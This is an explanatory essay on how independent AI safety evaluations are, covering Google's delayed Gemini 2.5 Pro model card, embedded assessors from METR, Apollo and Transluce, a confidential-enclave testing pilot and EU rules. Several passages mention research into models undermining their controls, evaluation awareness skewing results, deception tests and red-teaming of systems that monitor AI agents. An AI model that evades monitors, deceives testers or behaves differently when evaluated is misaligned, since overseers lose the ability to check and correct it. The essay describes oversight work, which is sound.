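Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release and that documentation would follow. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later. During those weeks, the public evidence that the tests had taken place was the company's own statement.

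Google had promised more than that at the White House in July 2023, when it agreed to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations and significant limitations. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither exception seems to cover the absence of a whole document.

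Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep their own basic transparency promises were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute contrasted the industry with makers of cars and planes, who can't put a product on the market and investigate its safety later. If the spokesperson was right, Google had tested first and failed only to publish, so Wachter's comparison fits this case less well, though nobody outside the company could tell whether that was true.

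Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It promised a fuller technical report once the model family became generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston called the card "meager". The card left out red-teaming results. Bankston thought this suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety tests, but he said it might have finished them and be holding the results until the full release.

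The 9 May version of the card includes an assurance result for the model released in March, which had low violation rates and was safer than Gemini 1.5. This supports the claim that Google ran the tests, but the card doesn't include the date of the tests. Including it would have answered Bankston's main suspicion without revealing the prompts.

Google has since published model cards more promptly. The Gemini 3 Pro card gives November 2025 as both the model's release date and its own publication date. Bankston had also worried that publishing a full report only "once per model family" would leave specialised versions without published results, even though further training can markedly change a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index now lists separate cards for many variants, including Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Some of these rely heavily on earlier cards. For Gemini 3.8 Flash,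 Google DeepMind published new content-safety results but refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for its evaluation approach. It also relies on the older model's frontier-safety results because it found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer one.

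## How do other laboratories do it, and how independent is an internal team?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also test their models before release. Google DeepMind's account of its testing focuses on keeping test prompts from the people who build the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have written more about what outside evaluators may see and publish.

| | Google DeepMind (assurance) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
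|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | Internal staff and specialists | Internal teams; outside evaluators add their own | Internal teams; outside laboratories add their own |
| Who runs them? | A group outside the development team | Internal teams and outside evaluators | Internal teams and outside laboratories |
| Do the builders see the internal prompts? | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who reviews the result? | The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | An internal stress-testing team and METR, for the 2025 risk report | An internal Safety Advisory Group, for severe risks |
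| Who can publish? | Google | Anthropic, and METR subject to redactions | OpenAI, and outside assessors subject to redactions |

"Not stated" means that Anthropic or OpenAI hasn't said whether its builders can read the prompts. Either company may still keep some of them hidden.

Anthropic's nearest counterpart to the assurance group is its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its released models would take harmful actions on their own, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The stress-testing team drafted an internal review, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote an independent one. METR read the drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both documents. Google DeepMind's assurance group scores models on hidden prompts, while these reviewers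 judged a written argument, so they could also object if it left out evidence.

OpenAI tests for severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, and outside laboratories supplement those tests. OpenAI has given them early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets them apply their own methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of the o3 model, and says that they received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

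Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's reason was that no single research team can explore every useful way to design such tests. A rival at least doesn't share the builder's release schedule, though it has its own commercial interests.

Less is public about Meta. Along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The exercise covered the risks of AI agents working inside the companies, so it doesn't show whether different people build and test Meta's models. xAI, the maker of Grok, did not take part.

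### How independent can colleagues be?

Using a separate team with hidden prompts removes one source of bias, because nobody can train the model on those prompts. But the team still shares an employer, a launch date and senior managers with the model's developers.

Suppose a laboratory's threshold is 3%, and two days before a launch the separate team counts 32 violating answers to 1,000 hidden prompts. The graders recheck the borderline answers and decide that three were acceptable, so the rate falls to 2.9% and the model passes. All three decisions may be correct, but the graders would probably not have rechecked if the first count had been 28. Rechecking only the unwelcome results biases the rate even when everyone is honest. Hidden prompts would not prevent this, though Google DeepMind's published material contains no sign of it happening.

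Companies have long addressed this problem with an internal audit function, which is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) applies this idea to AI. It uses a standard model that divides responsibility for risk among the staff who make a product, the specialists who check and challenge them, and the auditors who tell the board whether those arrangements work.

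On that model, Google DeepMind's assurance group belongs with the specialists. It tests the model and reports to the RSC, a panel of the laboratory's senior staff. An internal auditor would examine the assurance group itself, checking who set the thresholds, whether anyone had overruled a result, and whether the published summary matched the figures. Schuett also warns that management can capture an internal audit function, that audits slow work down, and that their value depends on how good the auditors are at spotting poor practice.

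In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, several of them then at Google, argued for internal audits. Outside auditors usually arrive after release and often can't see training data or design documents, which companies treat as trade secrets. Employees can read these, question the people who made the choices, and ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Raji and her colleagues proposed an audit that runs throughout development, in which auditors set the scope, map who is involved, collect documents, test the system and weigh the findings. They wanted this to complement outside scrutiny, partly because internal auditors may share their employer's blind spots.

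METR's work in 2026 supports both sides. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An internal team is at the lab all year and can test every checkpoint.

But newcomers also find things that insiders have missed. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which visitors attacked the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The visitors found new vulnerabilities at both companies. They had temporary insider access without being employees, and the laboratories began to offer roughly this arrangement on a larger scale that autumn.

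### Assessors inside the laboratories

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for more than a test just before release. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before the public sees it. The risk also depends on things that testing a finished model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Evaluation awareness can distort the results too. Apollo, a research organisation that studies deception by AI systems, adds that final-stage testing could not have caught the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

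The same objection applies to an assurance evaluation at the end of a training run. Google DeepMind's developers also test earlier checkpoints, but nobody independent runs those tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, citing the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on those terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that the company cannot veto the conclusions.

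METR published a review under the old terms five days later, which shows how its rights had changed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. An unused veto can still matter, because reviewers who know about it may soften a finding in advance.

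Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, with different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their question as whether models try to undermine the controls on them, during training, in tests or in internal use.
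- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, reviews the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety.

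Goodfire's task is closer to what Google DeepMind calls development evaluation than to assurance, even though Goodfire is an outside company. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the task to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's task is closest to an auditor's, since it checks the tests themselves.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete set of terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

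Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models Apollo's argument was about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings, so they can bypass the managers whose work is under review, much as Schuett recommends.

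An assessor learns a great deal from talking to employees, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

Delaying publication can also limit a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's tests were weak, since readers can't use that against anyone.

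NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Closer access also raises doubts about the assessors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its access lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and its people are too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's published test of independence excludes evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially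 or operationally. METR may well pass that test without meeting the auditors' standard.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published anything under the new arrangement. METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public, which counts against the suspicion that it is too friendly to do so. This doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

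### METR and the August risk report

Anthropic and METR disagreed over how to report AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's work. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that this version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

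Anthropic's public statement was therefore true of its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling of the pace of progress and how unsure the company was of it. The omissions mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses such a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

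METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Because this range is wide, METR did not show that Anthropic's August estimate was wrong, only that the public wording understated what the private evidence allowed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

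Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The assessment gives readers a second opinion from people who saw the evidence, but METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

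The same exercise would suit Google DeepMind's content tests. An outsider who saw the assurance violation rates could report whether "low" was a fair description without publishing any of the prompts.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind's August 2026 trial addressed a narrower problem than embedded assessment does. An outside tester with secret prompts normally has to send them to the company's computers, where the company could read them. Otherwise, the company must hand over the model's weights and risk losing its most valuable property. Isaac and colleagues note that companies have so far relied on contracts and promises not to record the prompts.

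The trial used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents other programs on the machine can't read. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the software running inside, so each side can check it before sending anything secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains who did what:

1. MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied prompts that they had never released.
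2. AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI, ran the test with the MLCommons prompts. The Singapore institute then ran one with its own.
3. Google DeepMind and the evaluators submitted their confidential code and material through PySyft, OpenMined's software, which also managed approvals.
4. PySyft ran the evaluation in an enclave on Google Cloud, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the prompts.
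5. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the method in 2024, but with GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. The 2026 trial was the first to use the method to protect real secrets.

Google DeepMind's ordinary assurance tests depend on staff following a rule about who may open a file. An enclave replaces that rule with a technical barrier that keeps the prompts from the whole company, including the assurance group. This makes the testing more independent, but Google still owns the cloud that runs the enclave, so the protection depends on the hardware and the checks on it.

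The secrecy also has drawbacks. For Gemini 2.5, Google's staff reviewed the answers that automated graders flagged. They couldn't do this in a double-blind test, so the evaluators would have to catch their own grading errors. Developers would also have no failing examples to learn from. Evaluators working through the enclave also don't get the training records or staff interviews that METR had at Anthropic.

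Neither announcement gives the model's scores; both refer to a joint technical report for the details.

Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, has objected to the term "double-blind". In medicine, the term means that neither the patients nor the researchers know who received the real treatment, so their expectations can't affect the result. In the Gemini trial, the evaluators knew which model they were testing. Each side hid its proprietary material from the other, which protects against leaks but not against a tester's expectations, so "mutually confidential" would be a more accurate name.

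### What European rules ask for

The arrangements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are voluntary, and the companies largely wrote the terms. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers evaluation.

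Under that chapter, companies must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. They can also skip it if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but then they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code also asks companies to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or another independent body that the risk process works. This comes close to Schuett's proposal.

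The systemic risks named in the code are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's baseline assurance mostly measures things outside that list, such as hate speech or unfair guesses about people in photographs. A company could therefore meet the code's requirement for outside evaluators and still have only its own staff test for ordinary violations.
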